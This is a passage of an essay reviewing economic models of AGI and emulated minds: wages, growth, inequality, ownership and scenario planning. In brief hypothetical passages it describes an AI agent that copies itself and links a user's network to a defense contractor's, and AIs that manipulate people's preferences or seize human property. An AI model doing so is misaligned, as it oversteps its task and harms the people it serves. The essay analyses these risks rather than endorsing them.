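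The proposal's remark about the transition has held up better. Hanson noted that a partial emulation is worth little, so ems would arrive abruptly and be hard to forecast. AI below human level is worth far more, so he expected he could say more about the period before and during the change. Economists can now observe some of that period directly.

### Machines that raise wages and then lower them

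Hanson had already built a formal model of this transition in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It begins with a standard equation for output:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. In this equation computers are complements to labor, since having more of them makes each worker more productive. Hanson then lets L include machines intelligent enough to replace people. Investors don't build these machines while computers are expensive. When computers get cheap enough they build them in large numbers, and the machines become substitutes for labor.

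In the steady state, the economy's growth rate is

(a + α × h + γ × c) ÷ (1 − β − γ),

where a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson sets a at 1%, h at 1.5%, α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 34.7%. Before machine intelligence, the economy grows by

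(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.48 = 4.3% a year.

Once machines can do human work, labor's weight of 0.25 moves from the slowly growing population to the rapidly cheapening computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 = 45% a year.

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Wages had been rising with output per person, but now a worker can charge no more than a machine costs for the same work, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. Humans could still grow richer if they owned a constant share of the capital.

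In a more realistic version, computers take over one type of job after another. Hanson considers a case where people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If output per person grew by 22% a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. He also considers jobs that only humans can do, perhaps because customers enjoy the status of being served by a person. If such jobs kept a weight of 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months and human wages would rise with it.

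The results depend heavily on how quickly computers get cheaper. Thompson and colleagues reproduce figures showing that the price of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Progress in the graphics chips used for AI stayed fast for longer. With an 8% decline, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 14% a year after machine intelligence arrives, so the economy would double in nearly five years. That would still be unprecedented for the world economy, but it is much slower than doubling every 18 months. Hanson also cited a forecast that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years in around 2025, which has not happened.

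### Wages set by compute

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) gives the most complete analysis of wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as knowing how to use compute to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work through robots. He assumes that replacing any type of human work takes a finite amount of compute and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

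Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. The first is bottleneck work, which must expand, or rise in value without limit, for output to keep rising. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. The second kind, which he calls supplementary in the paper and accessory in his slides, does not need to expand for the economy to keep growing. It might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

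A small example shows why AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work. Suppose a crate of vegetables requires an hour of farming and an hour of driving, and 100 people can do either job. Without AI, 50 farm and 50 drive. They deliver 50 crates an hour, so each person earns half a crate an hour.

Now suppose that 10 units of compute can replace an hour of farming, and 30 units can replace an hour of driving. If AI did all the farming and people did all the driving, output could never pass 100 crates an hour, however much compute there was. The economy can produce more by using some of its compute for driving as well. A crate made entirely by AI takes 40 units. People specialize in driving because that saves the most compute. An hour of driving saves 30 units, so it is worth 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 crates.

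| Units of compute per hour | Crates per hour | Crates paid to workers | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 200 | 75 | 37.5% |
| 97,000 | 2,500 | 75 | 3% |
| 997,000 | 25,000 | 75 | 0.3% |

Restrepo proves that this pattern is general. Wages settle at the value of the compute that workers save, output grows in step with compute, and labor's share of income tends to zero. Supplementary work doesn't change the result. People may keep all the jobs in hospitality, but these jobs can be stable without offering rising wages, because employers would switch to compute if it cost less than the workers' pay. In his slides, Restrepo also considers sport and art that people value because a human performs them. He thinks such work would support growing wages for only a select few, even if everyone valued it enormously.

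Average wages are higher than before in the example, and Restrepo has a simple argument that they can't be lower. If a typical group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, each would produce half a crate an hour. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they add the most to output, so they must be adding at least that much where they are now.

This is a claim about the average. If farmers could not learn to drive, an hour of their work would be worth 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 crates. That is half of what they earned before, assuming farmers and drivers had split each crate equally. The argument also requires that the zone without AI can get everything it needs. If a crate also requires land, AI farms could outbid the zone for that land. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

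Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. He therefore doesn't show that today's workers, who already benefit from computers, would gain from full automation. Thompson and colleagues also point out that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

Restrepo's result is far better for human workers than Hanson's, although both tie human pay to the cost of a machine substitute, as the em wage formula does. They disagree about what extra compute is worth. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Each new computer earns less than the last, and wages fall with those earnings. Restrepo assumes that doubling every input doubles output, so in the example a unit of compute always earns a fortieth of a crate. Thompson and colleagues doubt Restrepo's assumption because scarce materials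 such as rare earth minerals may limit growth even when AI can do all the work. If they are right, wages could fall much further than Restrepo expects.

The path to this outcome also affects workers' pay. If AI learned to farm first and compute was plentiful, all 100 people would drive and earn nearly a crate an hour, because only drivers would be scarce. When AI learned to drive, their pay would suddenly drop to 0.75 crates. If AI could do both jobs from the start and compute was the scarce input, pay would change gradually. So wages can rise during automation and fall later, as in Hanson's model.

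The limit may also be far away. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Compute would have to grow by a factor of about 100,000 to 10 million to equal the brainpower of humanity, at which point labor's share would have fallen to half. That would take 17 to 23 years if compute doubled annually.

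### A puzzle about the price of AI

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2025) asks whether AI that can do everything people do will be expensive or cheap. Two well-supported economic principles imply opposite answers.

The first principle is that labor keeps its value as the population grows. Wages may dip for a while, but people find new things to do. An AI that could start companies and invent products would also keep finding uses for more AI, so its price should stay high. The second principle is that manufactured goods get cheaper as demand rises, because manufacturers build more factories and learn to lower their costs. AI runs on chips, electricity and robots, so by this principle its price should fall. Byrnes guesses that it would cost well under \$0.10 an hour to run, which would leave people who compete with it unable to buy food.

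Byrnes argues that both processes would happen at once. Factories would expand whenever AI labor was worth more than it cost, and people would find new work for it whenever it was cheap. Neither process would naturally stop until factories and solar cells covered the Earth, so the economy would grow by much more than 100% a year. Most economists also hold a third principle, that growth on this scale is impossible, so Byrnes concludes that they have to give up one of the three.

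The two formal models avoid the puzzle in different ways. In Hanson's, the first principle does not hold, because diminishing returns make each additional machine worth less, and growth settles at 45%. In Restrepo's, compute keeps its value, but he takes the growth of compute as given and does not model the factories that make it. If those factories also became more efficient, each investment in compute would bring a higher return than the last and growth would accelerate, as Byrnes expects. Thompson and colleagues also urge economists to include the production of compute in such models.

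A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that whether the price is "high" or "low" depends on what one compares it with. Human pay could fall relative to a fixed yardstick while the prices of manufactured goods fell even faster. People would then live well by today's standards but still be very poor compared with the owners of capital. In the crate example, if better algorithms halved the compute needed for both jobs, an hour of driving would save half as much compute, but a crate would also take half as much to make, so the driver would still earn 0.75 crates. The reply is weaker for goods such as housing, which the commenter expected regulation to keep expensive.

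### Adding AGI to a textbook model

The economist Tom Cunningham reached a conclusion close to Byrnes's after two years of work on the economics of AI. His April 2026 draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, and treats it as ordinary labor. The draft supposes that the United States has 100 million AI workers in 2030 and that their number doubles every year. The 2030 figure is roughly one worker for each leading AI chip likely to exist by then, counted in units of Nvidia's H100.

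In the standard model, labor has an exponent of two thirds, so doubling labor multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of 59%. (Cunningham gives an increase of a third, which doesn't match that exponent.) The extra output pays for more capital, and soon output also roughly doubles each year. If the number of researchers grew by 100% a year instead of 5%, productivity would grow twenty times as fast. Limits on land, energy and minerals would eventually stop the process.

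The count of workers is too high by Restrepo's figures. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so matching one brain would take 10 to 1,000 H100s. But if the number of chips doubles every year, this difference delays Cunningham's scenario by only three to ten years.

Cunningham also considers slow adoption. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate that would halve a fixed gap in 20 years. If potential output doubles every year, after five years it is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has nearly tripled. But this calculation assumes that potential output keeps doubling while actual output lags behind. If most of the growth had to come from new chips and factories, the economy would have to build them out of its actual output, so slow adoption would also slow the growth of potential output.

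The usual objection is that some human task will hold everything else back. Cunningham answers that AGI can by definition do every task, so if such a task exists, AGI has not arrived. This is correct, but the dispute then becomes whether anyone will build such AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the scarce input to be people's capacity to check AI's work. In their model, AI can produce ever more output, but the amount people can verify limits its real value. Using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. Restrepo would treat checking as one more task that takes a finite amount of compute. The two models' predictions differ mainly because of their different assumptions about the technology.

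Cunningham's view is far from majority opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to Cunningham, they expected this to raise economic growth by only about 1.5 percentage points compared with slow progress in AI. Cunningham knows of no good reason for such a low figure, but says little about politics or war beyond predicting that they too would change completely. None of these models describes daily life as Hanson did for ems, and without a human brain to start from, there is much less to base such a description on.

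### Who owns the machines

If wages shrink to a tiny share of income, the distribution of income depends on who owns capital. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, hammers lose value and workers gain it. As the rich accumulated capital, returns therefore fell and wages rose. This effect no longer limits inequality once robots can use the hammers.

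Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, about 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel think it would be more unequal, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to making chips or robots. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

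Inequality would then keep growing if the rich went on saving more or earning higher returns. Suppose two families reinvest everything, and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 8%. The ratio between their fortunes doubles about every 38 years. Today a talented child of the poorer family might close the gap by working or founding a company, but AI would be better at both. Poor countries would face the same problem, since they have caught up with rich ones mainly by combining underused labor with imported machines. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, could prevent extreme inequality.

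Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. Unless machines replace labor perfectly, it reaches 100% only if capital grows without limit, which requires new investments to remain profitable forever. Rapid progress makes this harder by making existing machines obsolete. If a machine loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, it has to earn 33% a year. Accumulation stops once new machines would earn less than that, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80%.

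This is a good objection to treating a zero labor share as inevitable, but obsolescence is a weak reason to expect accumulation to stop. Machines become obsolete because newer ones do more for the same price. Hanson's model includes this effect. When computer prices halve every two years and the interest rate is 5%, a computer must earn about 40% of its price each year. Four years later, an equally powerful computer costs a quarter as much and must earn only 10% of the first computer's price each year. The number of machines in the model therefore grows very rapidly, even though each soon loses its value.

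Albrecht's second objection is that the tax would fall partly on workers. Savers who need a 3% return after tax will invest less until the return before tax rises enough to provide it. With fewer machines, workers are less productive and their wages fall. The easier it is to move or build capital, the more of the tax workers end up paying, and Trammell and Patel expect robot factories to be very easy to move and build. The objection is strongest during the transition, when most people still depend on wages. At the endpoint there are hardly any wages left to lose, and the harm from the tax is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. Even with slower growth, a family living on payments funded by the tax could be better off than one relying on wages alone.

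In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that inequality would grow without bound on these assumptions, but doubts that human ownership and property rights would survive AI this capable. Mowshowitz also questions whether inequality would be the main problem if they did survive. In an economy that rich, a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort, and somebody living on \$10 million a year might not mind that another family owned a galaxy. Mowshowitz is more concerned that great wealth turns into political power. The wealthy could then refuse to pay even the small tax, and people whose labor nobody needed could not pressure them by striking.

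## When labor, capital, property and preference lose their usual meaning

Hanson, Restrepo and Cunningham disagree about how fast a machine-run economy would grow and what people would earn in it, but they share a vocabulary in which workers earn wages, capital has owners, and people spend money on what they want. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2026 that advanced AI could make these concepts no longer apply, in which case better estimates of growth and earnings would not help.

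Kulveit says an economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, but deciding what to leave out is hard, and economists made those decisions for a world in which only humans act. Kulveit grants that their assumptions mostly held up when technologists expected instant communication and free knowledge to transform society. He does not expect them to hold for AI that can do whatever people can.

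### Labor and capital

In economics, capital is something people produce, own, accumulate and trade. Labor is the work people do, and nobody can own it. The division works because workers and machines differ in several ways at once. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it makes few decisions and can't learn a new job as the farmer can. A manufacturer can double its output of tractors fairly quickly, but nobody can quickly double the number of farmers.

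An AI worker combines features of capital and labor. A company can produce it like a tractor, and it can learn, decide and invent like a farmer. It might belong to that company or, if the law changed, to itself. Kulveit notes that these categories were already unclear in slave economies, where owners bought and sold the people who did the work.

Labor's share of income can depend heavily on whether AI systems are classified as labor or capital. Restrepo finds that this share falls toward zero, because the income from compute goes to its owners. Suppose instead that AI systems owned their compute and sold their services. Output and human pay could be the same, and people would be no better off, but statisticians might record nearly all income as wages, and labor's share would be close to 100%. Forecasts of labor's share are therefore informative about people only if "labor" means human labor.

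### Counting the participants

Theories of competition assume that someone can count the competitors. In a textbook model of a market with few sellers, each seller chooses how much to produce, given what the others produce. If the price is 100 minus the total quantity and each unit costs 10 to make, then *n* independent sellers arrive at a price of

(100 + 10*n*) ÷ (*n* + 1).

In a market where a single seller would charge 55 and nine competing sellers would end up at 19, nine copies of one AI could produce either price. The price is 19 if each copy pursues its own profit, and 55 if they all hold back output for their common benefit. Human firms can collude too, but they start with separate interests and have to reach an agreement, whereas copies may start with the same interests.

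Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the legal side with an invented case. In 2030, an AI agent offers to fix a user's slow internet connection, and the user accepts. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and some small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's home network has been using a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the AI that approved the connection. The original agent and its copies could count as one agent, because they began identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. A court that wants to deter such behavior needs to know which AI to punish.

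Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, but only through an AI that held its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since a mistake could lose them the computing power they all needed. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

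This is another selection argument. It simplifies counting by using budgets instead of minds, but it helps less with the theory of competition. Two A-corps run by copies of one model would look like competitors to a regulator, but they might set prices as if they were one firm.

### Preferences that others can change

Economists usually take people's wants as given and treat a purchase as evidence of what makes the buyer better off. Human wants change, but slowly enough that economists can leave explaining why to other fields.

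Kulveit compares an adult dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants by force or trickery, though usually they point out consequences or show her something new. They know so much more than she does that they could easily cheat her. She will probably also pick up their religion and patriotism. The law partly protects children by restricting what adults may do to them. If adults needed similar protection from AI, economists could no longer assume that people gain from the trades they freely make.

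The comparison may exaggerate the danger, because an adult could ask one AI to check another's claims, while a small child has few other advisers. But a seller could have an advantage without being more intelligent than its customer. An em running at a thousand times human speed could spend eight subjective hours preparing a reply while its human customer waited 29 seconds.

A milder version of the problem already exists. The Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, describes shoppers who once read reviews to choose a pair of sneakers and now ask a chatbot whether to buy sneakers at all or go out with friends. In a survey of Asia-Pacific customers, 74% had used AI tools to find, track or learn about products. Leigh concludes that choices are still evidence of welfare, but under narrower conditions.

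One reader of Kulveit's essay partly agreed with him, but noted that liberal societies already restrict addictive products while leaving most choices to individuals. Legislators could ban some forms of persuasion in the same way. Standard economics might then work well enough where people were protected from such persuasion, provided that officials could recognize it.

### Spending by AIs

In standard models, all production ultimately serves human consumption. Firms seek profit, but the profit goes to people who spend it. Kulveit argues that if AIs owned assets and had goals, their spending should count as consumption too.

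Whether spending counts as consumption can depend on who buys the goods. Steven Byrnes gives the example of a farm worked by slaves. Food for the slaves is a cost of growing wheat, like fuel for a tractor. If the slaves become free workers and buy the same food with their wages, the food counts as consumption and GDP rises, even though nobody eats more. Similarly, electricity for an AI is a business cost if a company owns the AI, but might be consumption if the AI pays its own bill.

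Byrnes argues that an economy would not have to collapse without human customers, as some people expect, because buyers need only money and something they want to do with it. Jeff Bezos puts about \$2 billion a year into the rocket company Blue Origin, and that money keeps people employed just as spending on movies does. AIs with large projects of their own could likewise keep factories busy. GDP could then grow quickly while people received less and less of what the factories made.

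AIs cannot own anything today. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that the law generally treats them as tools, products or services. It also describes a hypothetical father, Brad, who wants his AI companion to manage his intellectual property or run his nonprofit after he dies. The companion would decide how to use the assets without owning them. Spending could therefore start to follow AI goals before any legislature gave AIs property rights.

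### The boundaries of firms

Ronald Coase explained in 1937 why firms exist. Finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and enforcing the contract all cost money, so a firm does a job itself when doing so is cheaper than buying it. If a delivery costs \$6 to arrange through the market and \$5 to organize internally, the firm employs its own drivers.

AI could reduce both the internal cost and the market cost, and the result depends on which ends up lower. If the internal cost drops to 50 cents, the firm keeps its drivers if the market cost drops to \$1, but lets them go if it drops to 30 cents. Kulveit therefore thinks firms could change in unpredictable ways, or that the idea of a firm could become less coherent.

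According to the Australian Treasury lecture, some work is likely to move out of firms because AI agents can search, negotiate and check contracts very cheaply. The lecture also describes new costs. Applicants can flood employers with applications, and in housing, AI already makes it cheaper both to apply for permission to build and to object. Another of Kulveit's readers expected market costs to rise because fraud would get easier. This reader cited a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked for good suppliers, passed on the contact details of scammers. Since AI may raise some costs while lowering others, a forecaster cannot tell from the falling costs alone whether future firms will be larger or smaller.

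### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often appeal to comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in 1817. A producer who is worse at everything still gains from trading with a better one, because the better producer has limited time and must give up some of one task to do more of another.

Suppose an AI can draft 10 contracts or answer 20 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer 10 letters. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a contract for each letter it answers, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. So the person should answer the letters. Each hour the person spends on them saves the AI half an hour, in which it can draft five more contracts.

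Suppose an AI can draft ten contracts in an hour, and can write in half an hour the letters that take a person an hour. If there is only one AI and a contract sells for \$20, hiring the person to write letters for an hour frees the AI to draft five more contracts, worth \$100, so the AI's owner would pay the person up to \$100 an hour. But if anyone can start another copy of the AI for 10 cents an hour, competition pushes the price of a contract down to a cent. Nobody will then pay the person more than 5 cents for an hour of letters, because a copy can do the same work in half an hour.

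| | One AI | Unlimited copies at \$0.10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a contract | \$20 | \$0.01 |
| Value of an hour of AI time | \$200 | \$0.10 |
| Most the person can earn per hour by answering letters | \$100 | \$0.05 |
| What the person can earn per hour by drafting contracts | \$20 | \$0.01 |

Ricardo's principle holds in both columns. In each, the person earns up to five times as much from letters as from contracts. The cost of the AI's time used to be the value of the contracts it could have drafted, but is now the price of running one more copy. Kulveit suggests that wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage without contradicting the principle, which implies some gain from trade but not necessarily enough to live on.

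An hourly wage of 5 cents would be harmless if everything else had become equally cheap. An hour of work on letters would still buy five contracts, which is why Restrepo finds that average wages don't fall. But that result has an exception for scarce resources, such as the land and energy needed to produce food, which AI companies also want. If a day's food still cost \$5, buying it would take 100 hours of work.

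Hiring a person also has other costs. If an employer would have to spend 6 cents an hour explaining the work to somebody who thinks at human speed and then checking it, the employer won't offer that person a job.

The principle also does not imply that any essential task will be left to humans. Restrepo points out that when a large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods and set their relative price, while only the small one specializes. In his model, AI plays the role of the large country, so it takes on part of every essential task, as it did with the driving in the crate example.

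The argument from copying is weaker while chips are scarce. If other users would pay \$40 for an hour on the same hardware, the person could earn up to \$20 an hour from letters. Human pay therefore depends on how quickly manufacturers expand the hardware supply, as em wages do in Hanson's formula.

### Whether humans would keep their wealth

If wages fell that far, people would have to live on their investments. Hanson expects many to have them, since humans would own everything the em economy grew from. In the passage that Bet On It quotes, he compares humans to retirees. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone uses, and partly because they have retired friends and relatives. Workers also expect to retire. Ems wouldn't expect to become human, but retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.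 Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave human property alone if they shared laws and banks with humans and kept social ties to them. This hope applies only to humans who own assets, and Baum quotes the book's warning that those without them are "likely to starve".

Caplan first objects that Hanson undersells this outcome. If foragers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalized. Humans in the em era would be like shareholders, outnumbered by the workers but ultimately in charge.

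He then argues that the outcome wouldn't last. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so even a small risk in each em generation adds up. If each generation has a 0.5% chance of taking human property, the chance that it happens within *n* generations is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

The risk is 39% over 100 generations and reaches Caplan's figure of about 40% at 102. At 25 years each, 100 generations take 2,500 subjective years. At Hanson's typical speed, ems experience only 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations, in a calendar year, so the risk is 18% over one calendar year and 33% over a two-year em era.

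The calculation also assumes that each generation faces the same independent risk. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that shared law protects humans completely and a 10% chance that it is weak, with a 5% risk of failing in each generation. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the risk over 100 generations is only about 10%, because in most cases the law never fails. Caplan's general point still holds. Human property would have to survive centuries of em politics within a few months, and few legal systems have lasted that long. Caplan isn't worried, though, because he expects employers to copy docile people.

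Baum has a different fear, that smarter ems would trick or entice people out of their wealth. A shared legal system offers little protection against a bad bargain that the owner signs willingly, so unstable preferences can make property insecure.

Kulveit argues that ownership is often a row in a database that a state or company maintains, and that it lasts only as long as somebody with enough force and attention will enforce it. Shareholders control a company because courts would back them against its managers. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect people to hand even this control to AI. Firms that waited for slow human judgment would lose to firms that let AI decide, so owners would give up control one step at a time without anybody seizing it. Governments could face the same pressure, and then nobody could be sure that officials would enforce humans' ownership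 claims.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes an argument similar to Hanson's argument from shared law. It proposes giving AIs legal ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources they need. Many different AIs would exist, and each would want the law to protect it from the others as well as from humans, so they would have a reason to support the legal system even if they cared nothing for people.

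That is a good reason for AIs to want some law among themselves, but not necessarily one that includes humans. Slaveholding societies protected property among citizens while treating other people as property. The AIs' law would cover humans only if including them were easier for the AIs than excluding them. The argument in *Against Coercion* also depends on there being many AIs of similar strength. Growiec and Prettner think one AI may come to dominate, because its software can spread at no cost to all available hardware. They add that a lasting balance between several AIs would be bad for humans too.

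### Whether any conclusion changes

One of Kulveit's readers accepted that economists often choose misguided assumptions, but was disappointed that he gave no clear example of a model whose conclusion fails once AIs become consumers or influence what people want. Forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labor share seemed to the reader to hold in both cases. Kulveit answered that he hadn't wanted to critique individual papers in detail, and that their central assumptions were implicit and unlikely to hold.

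A robot factory adds to output whoever buys its products, so conclusions about growth are safer than conclusions about how people would live. Comparative advantage supports a good wage when AI time is scarce, but a negligible one when copies are cheap. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from compute through universal dividends, or treating compute as a public resource, as some countries treat land. Either could make everyone rich if humans still controlled the government. If they didn't, people could have only their wages despite the growth, and the worldwide capital tax that Trammell and Patel want would face the same difficulty.

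Kulveit thinks a narrow economic model can be useful if its author marks the assumptions and says where it applies. He objects when people present such a model as a forecast of the whole future, because every unmarked assumption is another way for it to be wrong. Restrepo meets this standard better than most. He states his two premises, AGI and ever more compute, and explains when his result about wages would not hold. But his premises don't cover who would enforce ownership of the compute.

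Economists also have professional reasons to keep the old categories. Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics who largely agrees with Kulveit, reports that reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

### Attempts to rebuild the theory

Growiec would replace the division between labor and capital with one between hardware and software. The working paper *Hardware and software*, published by the Brookings Institution, treats all production as physical action that somebody or something directs. Production therefore needs both hardware, or "brawn", which includes human muscle, machines and computer chips, and software, or "brains", which includes human thinking and computer programs. A forklift and a legal AI would both be capital in an ordinary model, but here the forklift's lifting counts as hardware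 and the legal AI's reasoning as software.

The hardware-software framework fits AI better because programs can be copied almost for free and hardware can't. Once AI can do all the thinking, the economy can grow only as fast as it adds chips and robots. Growiec and Prettner estimate that rate at 20 to 30% a year, the historical pace of computing, which would double output every two and a half to four years. People would keep jobs only as long as they cost less than machines. The framework leaves out who owns the machines, but in *The Hardware-Software Framework* (2025), Growiec writes that he has come to think future growth will most likely not benefit humanity.

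*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) makes a smaller change, keeping capital (machines and buildings) and human labor and adding artificial labor as a third input. Artificial labor replaces human labor directly, and the two together combine with capital. As automation spreads, more of the economy's saving comes from the income of AI and capital, and that saving pays for more automation. The model can therefore include workers that investors build, but somebody must still receive the income from those workers.

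According to the first of the two theorems behind the standard case for markets, if everything people care about has a price and nobody can manipulate prices, trade leads to a Pareto-efficient result, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) tries to repair this case by restating the theorem for an economy where an AI can have one of four statuses. A tool has no welfare. A delegate chooses for a person, and only the person's welfare counts. An agent's welfare counts because the AI directs its own economic life. A welfare subject's welfare counts on moral grounds, such as being conscious. If every AI is a tool and the other conditions hold, the restated theorem reduces to the ordinary one.

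For delegates, Perrier derives a limit on the harm. Suppose a shopping assistant scores every basket of goods its owner can afford, and its scores are never more than *e* points away from the basket's true value to the owner. Then

loss from letting the assistant choose ≤ 2*e*.

If *e* is 5, the assistant might score both a basket worth 60 and a basket worth 50 at 55. If it picks the one worth 50, the owner loses 10 points, which is the largest possible loss. Small errors in an AI's goals would therefore do limited damage to ordinary shopping, but this limit isn't reassuring if the errors are large or nobody can measure them.

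The restated theorem requires that society settle each AI's status before trade begins, that nobody manipulate other people's wants without paying for it or facing regulation, and that buyers can verify what they are getting. In Perrier's example, AI-made certificates of authenticity become so convincing that genuine and fraudulent goods sell at the same price. Perrier acknowledges that delegation, manipulation and fraud are familiar market failures. AI would mainly make them more common. The theorem is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast, because its conditions rule out much of what Kulveit fears.

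According to the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Plans to share the income from AI depend on something like this. Perrier's second *Post-AGI Economies* paper (2026) lists seven conditions that the standard proof would need in an economy with superintelligent AI. One is a rule for copying, merging and splitting AIs. Without it, an AI entitled to a \$1,000 payment could make 999 copies of itself and claim \$1 million.

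Another condition is that people's preferences don't change between the payments and the trading. Suppose a government gives everyone a share of the income from compute on Monday and markets open on Tuesday. If an AI can change people's preferences on Monday night, they may voluntarily trade away their shares on Tuesday. Baum's enticing ems would violate this condition. Perrier's conditions apply only to the standard proof, so some other arrangement might work. But a government that relied on the usual method would have to regulate persuasion and copying before it handed out any money.

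## What one detailed scenario can be worth under deep uncertainty

More data would not settle whether an AI worker is labor or capital, or whether humans will still own the machines. Decision analysts call this deep uncertainty. The research organization RAND defines it in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* as a situation where experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes a system, how probable the values of its main variables are, or how to value the outcomes. A gambler rolling dice is uncertain about the result but knows the model and the odds. Forecasters of a society of digital minds disagree about all three parts of RAND's definition. Human wages fall along with computer prices in Hanson's model but not in Restrepo's, and there are no agreed odds for either. Hanson and Hughes also could not agree whether many poor ems would be better than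 fewer, richer ones.

### Forecasts, scenario sets and baselines

A point forecast picks one outcome, such as an em economy that doubles every month, and anyone can check it later. But when nobody knows which model is right or how likely each outcome is, the forecast will usually be wrong, and a planner who trusted it will have prepared only for that outcome.

Scenario planning replaces the single forecast with several stories. In *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995), Paul Schoemaker explained how managers can identify the main trends and uncertainties, then build a series of scenarios that covers the range of possibilities. He meant this to counter overconfidence and tunnel vision.

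A recent example is *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The researchers discarded combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. For example, they ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, a pair of answers that appears in 128 of the 512 combinations. They also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because they thought these less relevant to policymakers, though not unlikely.

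The researchers assigned no probabilities, so readers can't tell from the set how much to worry about each story. According to Brookings (2020), futurists often switch from probabilities to possibilities because people reason badly about probabilities, but this leaves them open to other biases. There is also little evidence about whether the exercise works. Phadnis (2017), introducing field experiments on scenario planning, noted that researchers had rarely tested whether it influences planners' judgment.

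In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes use scenarios to look for actions today that would serve our long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures. The table gives invented scores for two policies in three futures.

| Policy | Ems come first | Trained AI comes first | Neither comes soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write laws on copying brains | 10 | 0 | 0 |
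| Give every citizen shares in companies | 7 | 7 | 2 |

A government that was 90% sure that ems would arrive would write the laws. If its advisers could not agree on the odds, it would do better to hand out shares. Handing out shares never scores more than 3 points below writing the laws, while writing the laws can score 7 points below handing out shares.

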